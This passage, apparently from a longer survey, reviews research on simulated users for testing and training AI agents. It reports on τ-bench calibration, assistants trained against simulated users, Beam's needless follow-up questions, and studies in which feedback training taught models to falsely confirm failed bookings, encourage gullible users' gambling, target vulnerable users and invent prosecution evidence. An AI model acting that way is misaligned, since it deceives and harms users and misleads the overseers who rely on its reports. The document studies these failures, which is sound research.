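The pass mark may still have been right in some of the 70.6% of failures, because customers can't see the database. If the agent says it has exchanged the thermostat but has ordered the wrong model, the customer leaves satisfied and discovers the error when the parcel arrives. In other cases the agent may have found a good solution that the task's author didn't anticipate, or done what a confused participant asked.

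Refusals complicate the comparison further, because sometimes the company's rules forbid what the customer wants and the agent is right to say no. Participants could report that the agent had clearly explained such a problem, and 81% of the conversations where they did so received a pass. Customers would notice the difference between a correct refusal and a completed exchange, but a single number doesn't show it.

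A developer therefore needs both the database, which shows what the agent changed, and the customer's judgment of whether the conversation was clear and the agent understood the request. An LLM judge is a poor replacement for the customer's judgment, because GPT-5.1 differed most from people on those two questions.

### Calibration error

A simulator could behave unlike a person and still predict how often an agent succeeds with people. Both studies test this with a calibration error. Seshadri and colleagues sort tasks into levels of difficulty and, at each level i, compare the agent's success rate with people, h_i, with its rate with simulated users, s_i:

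calibration error = Σ w_i × |h_i − s_i|.

The weight w_i is the share of human conversations at that level. The error is 0 if the rates match at every level.

The team ran each retail task five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer, and defined difficulty by the number of successes. It then chose three tasks at each of the six levels, from no successes to five. These are its results for two of the levels with participants in the United States:

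| Simulated runs that succeeded | Rate with simulator | Rate with people | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 5 | 0% | 30.8% | 30.8 points |
| 3 of 5 | 60% | 39.0% | 21.0 points |

With equal weights, the calibration error is 0.5 × 30.8 + 0.5 × 21.0 = 25.9 points. The average success rates are much closer, at 30% with the simulator and 34.9% with people, because the simulated rate was too low at one level and too high at the other. Over all six levels, the calibration error was 15.1 points.

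Zhou and colleagues' results show that the simulator that behaves most like people isn't necessarily the best calibrated. When they compared people with other people, the calibration error was 8.1 points. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the same error, although its overall similarity to people was only 60.3. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest overall similarity of any simulator, but its calibration error was 11.9 points. A developer who only wants to predict success rates might reasonably choose the less human-like simulator.

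### Too easy or too hard?

The two studies used different agents, tasks and people:

| | Zhou and colleagues | Seshadri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | GPT-5.2 | GPT-4o |
| Tasks tested with people | 165, retail and airline | 18, retail only |
| Participants | 451 in the United States | About 40 in most of nine groups, in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria |
| Agent's success with people | 63.6% | 45.2% (United States) |
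| Agent's success with simulators | Up to 77.8% | 50.0% |

In both studies, the agent did better on average with simulated customers than with people in the United States, although the gap in the second study was small. The second study's 50.0% follows from how the team chose the tasks, since three tasks at each level from 0% to 100% must average 50%.

The apparent contradiction concerns the hardest level, which contains only three tasks. Seshadri and colleagues put them there because every simulated run had failed, so the agent's success rate with people could only be the same or higher. Chance could produce part of the gap. A task that the agent passes 20% of the time will fail five times in a row about a third of the time, and some such tasks would succeed if rerun with the same simulator. The opposite happens at the easiest level, where the simulated success rate is 100% and can only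 be too high.

A second set of runs suggests that the levels are unstable. When the team told the simulator to be less polite, 11 of the 18 tasks moved to a different level. They attribute this to the new prompt, but some tasks would probably have moved without it. Zhou and colleagues reduce the problem by grouping tasks by average success across all the simulators, so a few unlucky runs matter less.

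The evidence that simulated customers are too easy on average is therefore stronger than the evidence that they exaggerate the hardest tasks. The gap at the 60% level is also harder to explain by chance in the five simulated runs, because errors there can go in either direction. However, that gap too rests on three tasks. Neither study tested a second agent with people, so the size of the gap may depend on the agent.

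### Which simulator, and which people?

Changing the simulator can change an agent's score even if the agent stays the same. Seshadri and colleagues tested the GPT-4o agent on all 115 retail tasks with four simulators. Its success rate was 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did. A company that updated its simulator along with its agent could mistake this difference for an improvement in the agent. Sonnet 4.5 may be better at playing the customer, or its training data may have included τ-bench's tasks.

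The agent's success also varied among people. In the United States, the researchers recruited White participants who described their everyday English as mostly Standard American English, and Black participants who described theirs as mostly African American Vernacular English (AAVE). The last two columns below cover participants of all ages:

| Participants in the United States | Success, aged 55 and over | Success, all ages | Calibration error |
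|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American English | 52.1% | 50.6% | 11.7 points |
| AAVE | 33.4% | 39.4% | 20.3 points |

The overall difference in success remained statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. The oldest AAVE group had only 22 people, so its figure is less certain. Because the recruitment didn't separate race from dialect, the study can't show whether the dialect itself or another difference between the groups caused the gap.

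Among participants aged 18 to 34, success rates didn't differ significantly between India, Kenya and Nigeria, ranging from 43.5% to 46.2%. The simulator's calibration error was higher for all three countries than for Standard American English speakers of the same age. An agent that does well with one simulated customer may therefore serve some groups much worse than its score suggests.

### Faults in the benchmark

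Some of τ-bench's tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that the airline's rules don't allow anyone to change, so the correct result is an unchanged database. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, showed that an agent that only returns empty replies passes 38% of the airline tasks. An agent based on GPT-4o had passed 35%.

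Other tasks have wrong answers. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a retail task whose expected result exchanges an item for the identical item, which the shop's rules forbid. In an airline task, the agent is supposed to issue a $150 certificate for a delayed flight without changing or cancelling the booking, although the rules require one of those steps first. An agent that follows the rules fails both tasks. Some instructions to the customer are also ambiguous, such as to pay with "the credit card" when the account has several. Cuadron and colleagues released a corrected version, τ-Bench Verified. Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page lists known problems in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks, and Princeton HAL offers the other 26 as a cleaner test.

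These faults affect the two comparisons with people differently. Zhou and colleagues used the same tasks for people and simulators, so a wrong answer should lower both success rates and have less effect on the gap between them. But it could explain why the program failed some conversations that people judged successful.

The simulated customers make mistakes too. In *τ²-Bench*, a successor from the company behind the original, Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025) report simulator errors in 40% of retail conversations, including critical errors in 12%. For a new set of telephone support tasks, they gave the customer a simulated phone. If the agent asks the customer to turn off airplane mode, the customer does so with a tool, and the phone's software determines what happens next. This left less for the language model to invent, and the error rate fell to 16%, with critical errors in 6%. systems-analysis.ru's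 *Τ bench* reports that the maintainers released a further corrected version, τ³-bench, in March 2026.

Despite these problems, simulated customers remain useful because they let researchers repeat a test cheaply and change one thing at a time. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, a 2026 paper that uses τ-bench to study how consistently agents perform, defends the database check as rigorous and deterministic. A deterministic check always gives the same verdict on the same result, but its rigour depends on the expected answer being right. New benchmarks still use simulated customers. *T1-Bench* (2026), for example, tests agents on services in several fields with no people in the conversations. Developers also train chat assistants on simulated conversations, so a simulator's habits can affect what the assistant learns.

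### Can a prompt make the customer more realistic?

One possible remedy is to tell the simulator how people behave. Zhou and colleagues tried this on 50 tasks, asking GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, push back and show frustration after errors.

| Measure | People | Usual prompt | More realistic prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite messages | 11% | 44% | 28% |
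| Share of the customer's words in the first two messages | 32% | 43% | 38% |
| Messages expressing uncertainty | 6% | 7% | 13% |
| Messages expressing emotion | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Calibration error | – | 18 points | 29 points |
| Overall similarity | – | 70.9 | 64.6 |

The simulator became less polite and held back more information, as people do. But it also became twice as uncertain as people and, despite the instruction to show frustration, expressed less emotion than before. Its overall similarity to people fell. The test used only one prompt for one model, so a better prompt might still work.

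Seshadri and colleagues also got mixed results when they told the simulated customer to be less polite. Calibration error fell by 4.9 points for AAVE speakers and 6.2 for participants in India, but rose by 2.4 for speakers of Standard American English. Giving the simulated customer a name and city from the participant's country improved calibration by 7.9 points for India but worsened it by 8.6 for Kenya, so a single prompt is unlikely to produce a customer who represents everyone.

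Human samples also need care. Zhou and colleagues used a language model to discard conversations in which participants had played their roles badly. One of the authors also checked a sample and accepted 40 conversations, but the model rejected 6 of them. If the model tended to reject awkward but genuine behaviour, the remaining participants would look more orderly than real customers.

Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons and then asking people to repeat a smaller set of tasks, including easy and hard ones from each field. Developers should report whether the agents' ranking stays the same. The ranking matters because many developers use benchmarks to choose between agents, and they would still choose the right one if a simulator inflated every agent's score equally. Both studies used a single agent in their tests with people, so they don't show whether simulators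 rank agents correctly.

A small human sample can detect only large differences between agents. With 100 separate conversations per agent and success rates near 64%, the standard error of the difference between two agents is almost 7 percentage points. A sample of this size could confirm a 15-point lead, but confirming a 5-point lead would require a much larger one.

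## Chat assistants trained against simulated users

τ-bench uses simulated customers to test an agent. Developers also use simulated users to train chat assistants, which can then practise whole conversations without anyone having to talk to a half-trained model. The risk is that the assistant learns to serve the simulator and not people. Suh and colleagues measured this risk by training copies of one assistant with different simulators, keeping the rest of the training the same, and asking 283 people to compare the results.

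### A hidden goal and five exchanges

Each training conversation has a goal, such as getting a text rewritten concisely. A language model wrote these goals by summarising real conversations in WildChat. The simulator receives the goal, but the assistant has to infer it from the simulator's messages, as it would with a person. The conversation ends when the simulator signals that it has finished, or after five exchanges, a limit that covers 91% of WildChat conversations.

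Since the user's messages determine which situation the assistant faces next, the probability of a whole conversation is a product over its exchanges:

P(conversation) = Π P_user(message | conversation so far) × P_assistant(reply | conversation so far and message).

Training changes only how the assistant replies, but which replies are best depends on how the user responds. Suppose someone wants a wedding toast. The assistant can write one immediately, which scores 7, or first ask what the couple are like. If it asks, the conversation scores 9 when the user answers and 4 when they ignore the question. With a simulator that answers 90% of the time, asking scores 8.5 on average, so the assistant learns to ask. If only 40% of real people answer, asking scores 6 on average, so writing the toast immediately would have served them better.

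In the experiment, two LLM judges read the finished conversation and the hidden goal. Each gives a score from 0 to 10 for how well the assistant met the goal and how useful and clear it was, and the average is the reward. A method called GRPO then compares five conversations that began in the same way. Each conversation gets the advantage

A = (score − group average) / group standard deviation.

If the scores are 6, 7, 7, 7 and 8, the best conversation gets an advantage of about +1.6 and the worst about −1.6. The advantage replaces the reward in a policy gradient, the method Cursor uses for Tab. One training run used about 100,000 simulated conversations.

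Suh and colleagues compared four simulators, all built on the same model with 14 billion parameters:

- **Basic role-play:** Instructions tell the model to act as a user who is vague at first and sometimes makes mistakes. The model writes every message.
- **Real openings:** The first message comes from a WildChat user, and the model plays the rest of the conversation.
- **Personas:** The conversation has a real opening, and the model also receives a randomly chosen manner, such as being impatient or typing carelessly.
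- **Fine-tuned:** The researchers trained the model to predict the users' messages in about 269,000 WildChat conversations. It also starts from a real opening.

The fine-tuned simulator is a behavioural clone of ChatGPT's users, much like the clone of human players that Carroll and colleagues used as a training partner in Overcooked.

### What people preferred

The user study covered the untrained assistant and the versions trained with basic role-play and with the fine-tuned simulator. Participants worked on a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement, on a topic they picked from a list. Each wrote at least five messages and saw replies from two unnamed assistants side by side. They chose one reply and explained why, and the conversation continued from there. At least 90 people judged each pair of assistants. Ties count as half a win:

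| Comparison | Share won by the first assistant |
|---|---|
| Trained with basic role-play, against untrained | 50.6% ± 4.2 |
| Trained with the fine-tuned simulator, against untrained | 58.1% ± 3.8 |
| Trained with the fine-tuned simulator, against trained with basic role-play | 57.3% ± 3.8 |

People detected no gain from training with basic role-play, although a small one is possible. Training with the fine-tuned simulator produced a clear but moderate gain, about 16 more wins than losses per 100 comparisons. Participants often called the replies of the assistant trained this way personal and attentive to context, though some found them too long or too literary. They found the basic role-play assistant's drafts thorough and polished, but often said that it was stiff and overused bullet points.

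The participants typically stated their preferences within about two minutes of reading the replies. The study didn't measure whether they later used the text or still liked it. Because both assistants had to continue from whichever reply the participant chose, the study tested the assistants' next replies more than their ability to guide a whole conversation.

Unlike the assistant trained with basic role-play, the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator had practised on real opening messages. Some of its advantage with people may therefore have come from those openings rather than from the simulator's later messages.

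### Which part of the recordings helped?

An automatic test, WildBench, helps separate the two. It consists of 1,024 difficult WildChat conversations that the researchers kept out of training. The assistant writes the last reply in each, and LLM judges check it against a list of about 11 requirements. The judges were different models from those that supplied the training reward.

| Simulator used in training | Wins against the untrained assistant | Requirements met |
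|---|---|---|
| None | – | 51.1% |
| Basic role-play | 55.4% | 53.6% |
| Real openings | 59.9% | 56.6% |
| Personas | 61.3% | 57.7% |
| Fine-tuned | 68.4% | 61.5% |

Real openings account for about a third of the difference between basic role-play and the fine-tuned simulator. Adding personas had no detectable effect. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator still beat the one trained with personas 58.5% of the time, so the later messages also mattered, at least to the judges.

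Training with the fine-tuned simulator instead of basic role-play raised the share of requirements the assistant met by 12.9 percentage points in creative writing and 10.2 in editing, but the differences in mathematics and coding were not significant. Suh and colleagues suggest that success in those subjects depends mostly on whether the assistant can solve the problem, which practice with a realistic user doesn't teach. In open-ended writing, the assistant has to keep adapting to what the user wants.

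Larger fine-tuned simulators predicted real users' messages better and produced better assistants. Assistants trained against simulators with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters met 60.7%, 61.5% and 64.8% of the requirements. Larger role-playing models helped much less. Replacing the 14-billion-parameter persona simulator with newer models of 14 and 32 billion parameters changed the share from 57.7% to 57.5% and 59.2%, respectively. The paper reports no significant gain from scale here, although its figures show that the assistant trained with the larger of the newer models narrowly beat the other (53.3% ± 2.7). More capable models write more fluently, but that doesn't make their messages more like a hurried person's.

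The recordings can also help without a simulator. In a further experiment, an assistant was trained by writing single replies at points in recorded conversations, with the same judges scoring each reply. It did about as well on WildBench as the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator, winning 49.3% ± 2.8 of their comparisons, and it beat all those trained with role-play. WildBench favours this method because it also asks for one reply to a fixed conversation. In full conversations with simulated users, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator scored 0.9 to 2.2 points higher out of 100. No people tested the single-reply version, so the evidence that practising whole conversations helps much beyond using the recordings alone is fairly weak.

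### Testing with an unfamiliar simulator

During training with basic role-play, the assistant's average score with its own simulator rose from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. People didn't notice an improvement, but a developer who tested the assistant only with that simulator would have seen a large one.

Suh and colleagues therefore paired each assistant with simulators it had not met. One of these was a second fine-tuned simulator, trained on separate conversations with newer versions of ChatGPT:

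| Simulator used in the test | Untrained assistant | Trained with basic role-play | Trained with personas | Trained with the fine-tuned simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic role-play | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Fine-tuned | 60.9 | 72.9 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Second fine-tuned | 61.1 | 73.0 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

The three trained assistants look equally good when tested with the basic role-play simulator. When tested with the other two simulators, the assistants trained with basic role-play and with the fine-tuned simulator differ by almost 10 points. In a similar comparison, the gap between the assistants trained with real openings and with the fine-tuned simulator grew as the conversation went on, as one would expect if early mistakes lead to situations the assistant never practised.

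The researchers propose this kind of test as a cheap substitute for a user study. It ranked the assistants correctly but exaggerated the benefit of basic role-play. Even with the unfamiliar simulator, the assistant trained with basic role-play scored 12 points higher than the untrained one, yet people couldn't tell the two apart. One reason may be that the scores came from the same judges used in training, and the assistant had learned what those judges score highly. Another may be that people tested the assistants only on writing tasks, while the simulated conversations covered many subjects.

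The assistants were also small: the main one had 3 billion parameters, and a version with 1.5 billion gave the same ranking on WildBench. A large modern assistant may already handle awkward messages and have less to gain. Almost all the evidence beyond the user study comes from LLM judges, and all the recorded conversations are in English and come from WildChat.

### Other assistants, and whether people tested them

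The role-playing instructions, the judges' scoring guide and the user study design all come from *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025), which used a role-playing simulator to train assistants to collaborate over several exchanges. *CollabLLM* also tested its assistants with people. The null result for basic role-play comes from one small assistant and a setup that reuses only parts of *CollabLLM*, so it doesn't establish how well *CollabLLM*'s own assistants serve people.

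Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *UserRL*, trained models with 4 and 8 billion parameters in environments that included travel planning, guessing games and a version of τ-bench. A language model played the user, while fixed rules determined how much progress the assistant had made. They had to solve a problem that scripted rewards create for questions. A clarifying question earns nothing when the assistant asks it, even if the answer later leads to success. When each turn kept only its own reward, training quickly collapsed. The best results came from giving every turn in a conversation equal credit and scoring the conversation as

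Σ γ^(j−1) × r_j,

where r_j is the reward at turn j and γ is the discount factor. Equal credit encourages useful questions, but it also rewards an irrelevant question in a conversation that happens to end well.

People replaced the simulated user in two of the eight environments. In one, the assistant had to guess what the user was thinking of. The larger model scored 0.561 with GPT-4o as the user and 0.780 with people, or 23 and 32 of the 41 test games. GPT-4o typically answered "Yes", "No" or "Maybe", while people treated the game as a joint effort and gave hints, such as roughly how long ago an event had happened. People were easier partners than the simulator, the opposite of what Zhou and colleagues found in τ-bench. The test shows that the trained models can work with people. But Qian and colleagues didn't report how an untrained model did with people, so the test doesn't show whether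 the training helped.

They also found that training with GPT-4o as the user generally gave better results than training with a cheaper model. They acknowledge that this advantage may be partly due to familiarity, because GPT-4o also played the user in the evaluation.

Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026), in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, removed the separate judge. Before writing each message, their simulator privately assesses the assistant's last reply. The assessment includes a thought, a rating from 1 to 5, which is used as the reward, and a note on whether the assistant followed the instruction. This design cut the computation needed for training by more than half.

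The ratings still come from a model rather than from users. WildChat records what people wrote but not how satisfied they were, so Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro read each conversation, including the user's next message, and wrote the assessments from which the simulator learned. The researchers checked the simulator's ratings against 909 other conversations that real users had rated. Its ratings correlated with the users' at about 0.4, compared with 0.24 to 0.34 for models instructed to play a user, though the advantage was not significant at the largest model size. At a correlation of 0.4, the simulator's rating contains some information about a person's opinion but is often wrong about a particular conversation.

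No one tested the resulting assistants with people. On WildBench, the share of requirements met rose from 28.8% without training to 41.4% with the new simulator and 40.5% with an ordinary role-playing model, when each supplied its own ratings. With a separate judge, the figures were 41.1% and 39.8%. Naous and colleagues consider this consistent with the earlier experiment, but the fine-tuned simulator's advantage was much larger there. An assistant of the same size met 42.9% of the requirements after training with the fine-tuned simulator and 37.8% after training with role-play and real openings. The newer study used a smaller simulator and different judges, which may explain why the results differ, but the difference makes the size of the benefit less certain.

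### Needless questions in Beam

Training with simulated users can teach a model a habit that suits only some conversations. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a 501-billion-parameter model, far larger than the assistants above. Part of its training used simulated users who needed help with tasks such as customer service. These users didn't always give all the necessary information at the start, and some tasks explicitly required the model to ask for it. The developers then noticed the model asking unnecessary follow-up questions in ordinary conversations.

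Cursor's Composer had learned to ask needless questions because asking could never reduce its reward. In Beam's case, questions had been appropriate in the training tasks, but the model also asked them when it could simply have answered the request.

Reflection added two automatic graders to the reward for helpfulness. One penalised unnecessary content, such as superfluous follow-up questions, and the other penalised withholding content, for instance by asking for clarification instead of answering. The developers checked the graders against human labels, gave more reliable flags more weight, and multiplied the original reward by the graders' factors. For example, if an answer with a needless question would have earned 0.8 and a plain answer 0.7, a factor of 0.75 would lower the first to 0.6, so training would favour the plain answer.

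The report says that the penalties reduced follow-up questions and clarifications, but gives no figures for this. Fewer questions is also an imperfect target, since a model can stop asking even when it should ask. In the wedding example, the developer would have to check that the assistant still asks people who are likely to answer.

Human raters compared the model's answers with those of GLM-5.2, another open model, and their choices matched the win rate that an automatic judge had predicted. This supports using the judge to measure general conversational quality, but the comparison doesn't show how people reacted to the change in the number of questions.

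### What recordings can and cannot add

A simulator trained on recordings learns from people who weren't told to act like users. The role-playing models, for example, almost never ended a conversation, whereas the fine-tuned one usually recognised when the real user had stopped. Suh and colleagues found that simulators that matched people in message length, meaning and when to stop tended to produce better assistants, but matching people's word length or capitalisation was not linked to better assistants.

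*Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to improve a simulator without training an assistant. An LLM judge writes criticism of the simulator's behaviour. The simulator tries again with the criticism as input, and training on both attempts teaches it to do better without the criticism. Its score on one test of user simulation rose from 0.547 to 0.713, but that score doesn't measure whether an assistant trained with the simulator would serve people better.

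Recorded conversations also can't show how people would respond to replies they never received. The main fine-tuned simulator was trained on conversations people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between April 2023 and May 2024. As the assistant changes during training, its conversations become unlike the ones in that data, and the simulator has to extrapolate how users would respond. The assistant may then learn to exploit the simulator's errors.

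One remedy is to start from the middle of a real conversation and simulate only the next message or two, so that fewer errors build up. But an assistant trained on such short exchanges may never learn to ask a question that only helps three messages later. The other remedy is to let people talk to the new assistant and retrain the simulator on those conversations, much as DAgger retrains a policy on an expert's corrections. This requires some of the human effort that simulation was meant to avoid.

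Chat logs also do not usually record what users thought. A user who stops writing may have got what they wanted or may have given up. In the data that Naous and colleagues labelled, 84.6% of users' reactions were neutral, with neither praise nor criticism. A simulator can learn to stop at the same point as these users without learning which of them were satisfied, so a judge or another model has to supply the reward.

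What people value in a reply also changes as assistants improve. Reflection collected new human ratings every two weeks on answers from its latest versions. For the early versions, raters' overall preferences depended most on whether an answer covered everything in the request. For later versions, coverage mattered less and focus mattered more. A simulator or judge fitted to the first set of ratings would have kept rewarding longer, more complete answers after people had started to prefer more focused ones.

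## Simulated gullible users: agents that learn to manipulate the rating

Suh and colleagues wanted simulated users who behaved like real ones. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, deliberately made theirs gullible, so that the users gave high ratings to replies that harmed or deceived them. Here the agent can earn a better rating by causing the person's mistakes, which were outside its control in the off-switch game.

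The main experiments trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model that its developers had already trained to be safe, in four settings:

| Setting | What the user wants | What earns a high rating | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Help with a harmful temptation, such as gambling | Encouragement to give in | To encourage the user and leave out the consequences |
| Bookings | A flight, room, table or ticket | Apparent success | To hide that the booking had failed |
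| Advice | An opinion on trying something risky for the first time | A good experience after going ahead | To play down the risks |
| Politics | An opinion on a political question | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Another language model played the user and rated the replies from 1 to 10. The researchers turned these ratings into simulated thumbs and trained on them repeatedly:

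1. The current model talks to a new batch of simulated users, who rate it.
2. The best-rated sixteenth of the conversations get a thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth a thumbs-down. In a batch of 160, that is 10 of each.
3. A method called KTO, which learns from single good or bad examples instead of pairs, makes replies like the first group more probable and replies like the second less probable.
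4. The new model starts the next round.

Simulated users rated the current model's own replies, imitating the preferences people state immediately after an interaction. No real person gave a rating or tested the trained model. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme as training continued.

### A booking that never happened

In one conversation, a user wants theatre tickets as an anniversary surprise for their parents. The user gives the show, the date and the number of tickets, and the agent calls its booking tool. The tool returns an error because the database is down. The user sees only what the agent writes next, not the call or the error.

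The simulated user tends to give a poor rating if the agent reports the error and a good one if it says that the tickets are booked. Training therefore makes false confirmations more common in the next round. The agent also learned to avoid mentioning the error by asking for more details as if nothing had gone wrong, or by questioning whether the user should book at all, for example because of the weather in New York.

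Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, explain why this happens even if the person rates sensibly on the evidence they have. A person can only rate what they believe happened. If s is the true course of events and o is what the person saw of it, the apparent value is

G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′|o) × G(s′),

where G is the true value of a course of events and B is the probability the person gives to each one that might lie behind what they saw.

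Suppose a booking is worth 10 to the user and a false confirmation is worth −5, because they turn up without tickets. The booking fails, but the agent writes "your tickets are booked", and the user thinks there is a 90% chance that this is true. The message then has an apparent value of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−5) = 8.5, but a true value of −5. An honest report of the error has an apparent and true value of 0. The user therefore rates the lie above the honest report, and more ratings of the same kind would only reinforce that ranking in the reward model.

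Lang and colleagues call this "deceptive inflation", in which the agent makes people overestimate its performance. The opposite fault is "overjustification", where the agent does good work but puts unnecessary effort into making it look good, for example by filling its output with needlessly detailed logs. They prove that, when what people see depends only on what happened, a policy that looks best but isn't must show at least one of these faults. If people knew exactly how the agent behaved, they would discount its claims correctly and the problem would disappear. A developer could also try to correct for what raters can't see, but would need to know what the raters believe about it, and even that sometimes leaves the true values uncertain.

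A simpler remedy is to ask for the rating later. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a simulated shopping assistant. A customer who buys nothing scores 0, and one who buys a product without the feature they need scores −1. Otherwise, the score is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $500 when a suitable one cost $400 scores 0.8.

When an LLM judge rated the conversation immediately, training raised satisfaction but pushed the average true score below zero. One model told a customer that two televisions had the 8K resolution the customer needed, when neither did. Liang and colleagues then had a language model simulate the purchase and its outcome before the judge gave its rating. With this change, satisfaction and the true score both rose, and the model said that no television in the list had 8K. They also report that people in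 an online study did better and were more satisfied with this version.

The simulated outcome can help even if it isn't perfectly accurate. It depends on the facts about the product and the customer's choice, so the assistant can't improve it by making false claims. In the theatre example, the user would rate the agent after finding out that they had no tickets. This method still requires someone to know which outcomes to simulate.

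### Two users in a hundred

Not every user would reward a chatbot for encouraging their gambling, so Williams and colleagues mixed gullible users with others who gave high ratings to sound advice. In the therapy-talk setting, the model received notes about each user, including character traits. Even when only 2% of users were gullible, it learned to encourage their harmful behaviour while giving the others appropriate advice.

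Suppose 1,000 people use the chatbot, and 20 of them are gullible. The other 980 rate good advice 8 and harmful encouragement 2. The gullible users rate good advice 4 and harmful encouragement 10.

| What the model does | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Gives everyone good advice | (980 × 8 + 20 × 4) / 1,000 = 7.92 |
| Encourages everyone | (980 × 2 + 20 × 10) / 1,000 = 2.16 |
| Encourages only the gullible users | (980 × 8 + 20 × 10) / 1,000 = 8.04 |

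Targeting earns the highest average, so to the developer it looks like a slight improvement. An independent expert who rated every conversation might give the harmful replies 1 instead of 8, but the expert's average would fall only from 8 to 7.86. Someone who read 50 random conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing no harmful replies.

Hiding the character traits wouldn't solve the problem. In follow-up experiments, where half the users were gullible, Williams and colleagues replaced the revealing traits with a favourite colour, red for gullible users and blue for the rest. The model learned to use the colour faster than it had learned to use the original traits. They suggest that describing a user as gullible may at first make a safety-trained model more careful.

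In another version, both kinds of user opened with identical messages, so the model could tell them apart only by how they responded. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gullible users and 20% of those with others. With the ratings in the example, encouragement gains 6 points with a gullible user and loses 6 with anyone else, so despite some mistakes, it raises the expected rating whenever the model estimates a more than 50% chance that the user is gullible.

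Paid raters are harder to target in this way because the model usually has no information about the individual who will judge its answer. It can still learn tricks that work on raters in general. A chatbot with a memory of its users has much more information for targeting them, but it can also use that information to give them useful personal advice.

### Two repairs, and tests that missed the problem

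Williams and colleagues first tried to prevent the harm by adding ordinary safety examples to every round of training, taken from public collections of human judgements about safe and unsafe replies. Even when these examples made up 75% of the training data, they reduced the harmful behaviour only slightly. In therapy conversations, the model could learn to refuse the dangerous requests in the safety data and still encourage a gullible user, whose conversation looked quite different from those requests.

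The second repair used an LLM judge to remove harmful conversations before training. It often helped, but none of the four versions was clearly best. In therapy talk and politics, the judge caught most of the harmful replies, but the model still produced them after training only on borderline conversations that the judge had let through.

In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from claiming success, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead. The judge missed many of these subtler replies, even though its input included the failed tool call and its instructions gave hiding errors from the user as an example of deception.

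Suppose the user would rate a false confirmation 9, being talked out of the trip 6, and an admission of the error 3. If a filter removes the false confirmation, training favours talking the user out of the trip, because that is now the best-rated reply, while admitting the error still earns only a 3. One version of the filter also used the rejected conversations as bad examples, but this penalises only the faults that the judge notices. Developers would also need to reward admitting the error, for example by having someone who can see the tool's output rate the reply.

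Standard tests mostly failed to reveal what the models had learned. In one sycophancy test, the model gets a quiz question with a remark such as "I think the answer is" followed by a right or wrong answer. Another checks whether a model praises an essay, poem or proof more when the user says they like it. In a toxicity test, the model completes sentences, which are then checked for offensive language. User-feedback training often had no effect on these scores, and when only 2% of users in therapy conversations were gullible, the trained model's scores were no different from the original model's.

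The tests can miss harmful habits even when those habits spread beyond the exact conversations in training. The model trained to give risky advice, for example, also lied about bookings, which it had never been trained to do. But a quiz question contains little to suggest that the user is easily led, and a model can encourage someone's gambling without using offensive words. Mixing in safety data raised some models' test scores even though they were still harmful in therapy conversations, so a developer who relied on the scores would have thought the problem was fixed. Better tests would need to include the kinds of user a model might target. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, a 2026 paper, is about measuring and detecting this kind of manipulation.

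Reading the model's reasoning might not show whether it is safe either. When Williams and colleagues asked a trained model to write down its reasoning before replying, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. They had to use an extreme prompt to get detailed reasons, and written reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at its answer. A developer who read this reasoning could still notice the harmful plan, but would be wrong to treat the model's stated concern for the user as evidence of safety.

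### From simulated users to real ones

The experiment shows what a training method does with exploitable feedback, but it doesn't measure how often real users provide such feedback. Some of its conditions are also artificial. The booking tool always fails, so the model never earns a good rating for an actual booking. In the advice setting, the users who take the risk have a good experience. Williams and colleagues acknowledge both points and say they aimed to show that such behaviour can emerge in plausible situations.

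Harmful behaviour also increased in Google's Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters, so the results aren't limited to one small model. An earlier training method gave similar results more slowly. All these models date from 2024 and are weak by current standards. A more capable model might resist such training better, or it might be better at identifying which users to target. Longer conversations might also allow more elaborate manipulation, but training on conversations of up to 10 turns was too unstable to test this properly.

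In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) found a related effect in newer models. A model played the prosecutor in cases taken from the trial records of the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. It was supposed to use only the evidence in the case, and it was rewarded mainly for increasing a simulated juror's stated probability of conviction.

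With a sceptical juror, who started at 10%, training made the prosecutor far more persuasive but also raised the number of invented claims from about one per trial to more than six. The trained models became worse at recognising such claims as false, so the inventions weren't always deliberate. But teaching the models to recognise invented claims almost perfectly didn't make their arguments more honest overall.

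Directly penalising dishonest and coercive tactics worked better. It more than halved their number, but persuasiveness then rose by only about a quarter. Combining the penalty with instructions on acceptable tactics and honest examples from a stronger model worked best. The evidence for these fixes is weaker than it looks, because the same model played the juror, imposed the penalties and counted the violations. Some of the improvement could come from the agent learning which violations that model overlooks.

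The result from Wei and colleagues supports the more general claim that a reward for changing someone's mind can favour any tactic that works, honest or not. Logical arguments also tended to persuade the juror, but nothing in the reward made the model prefer them. Wei and colleagues didn't mix gullible and careful jurors, so this isn't a replication of the 2% result.

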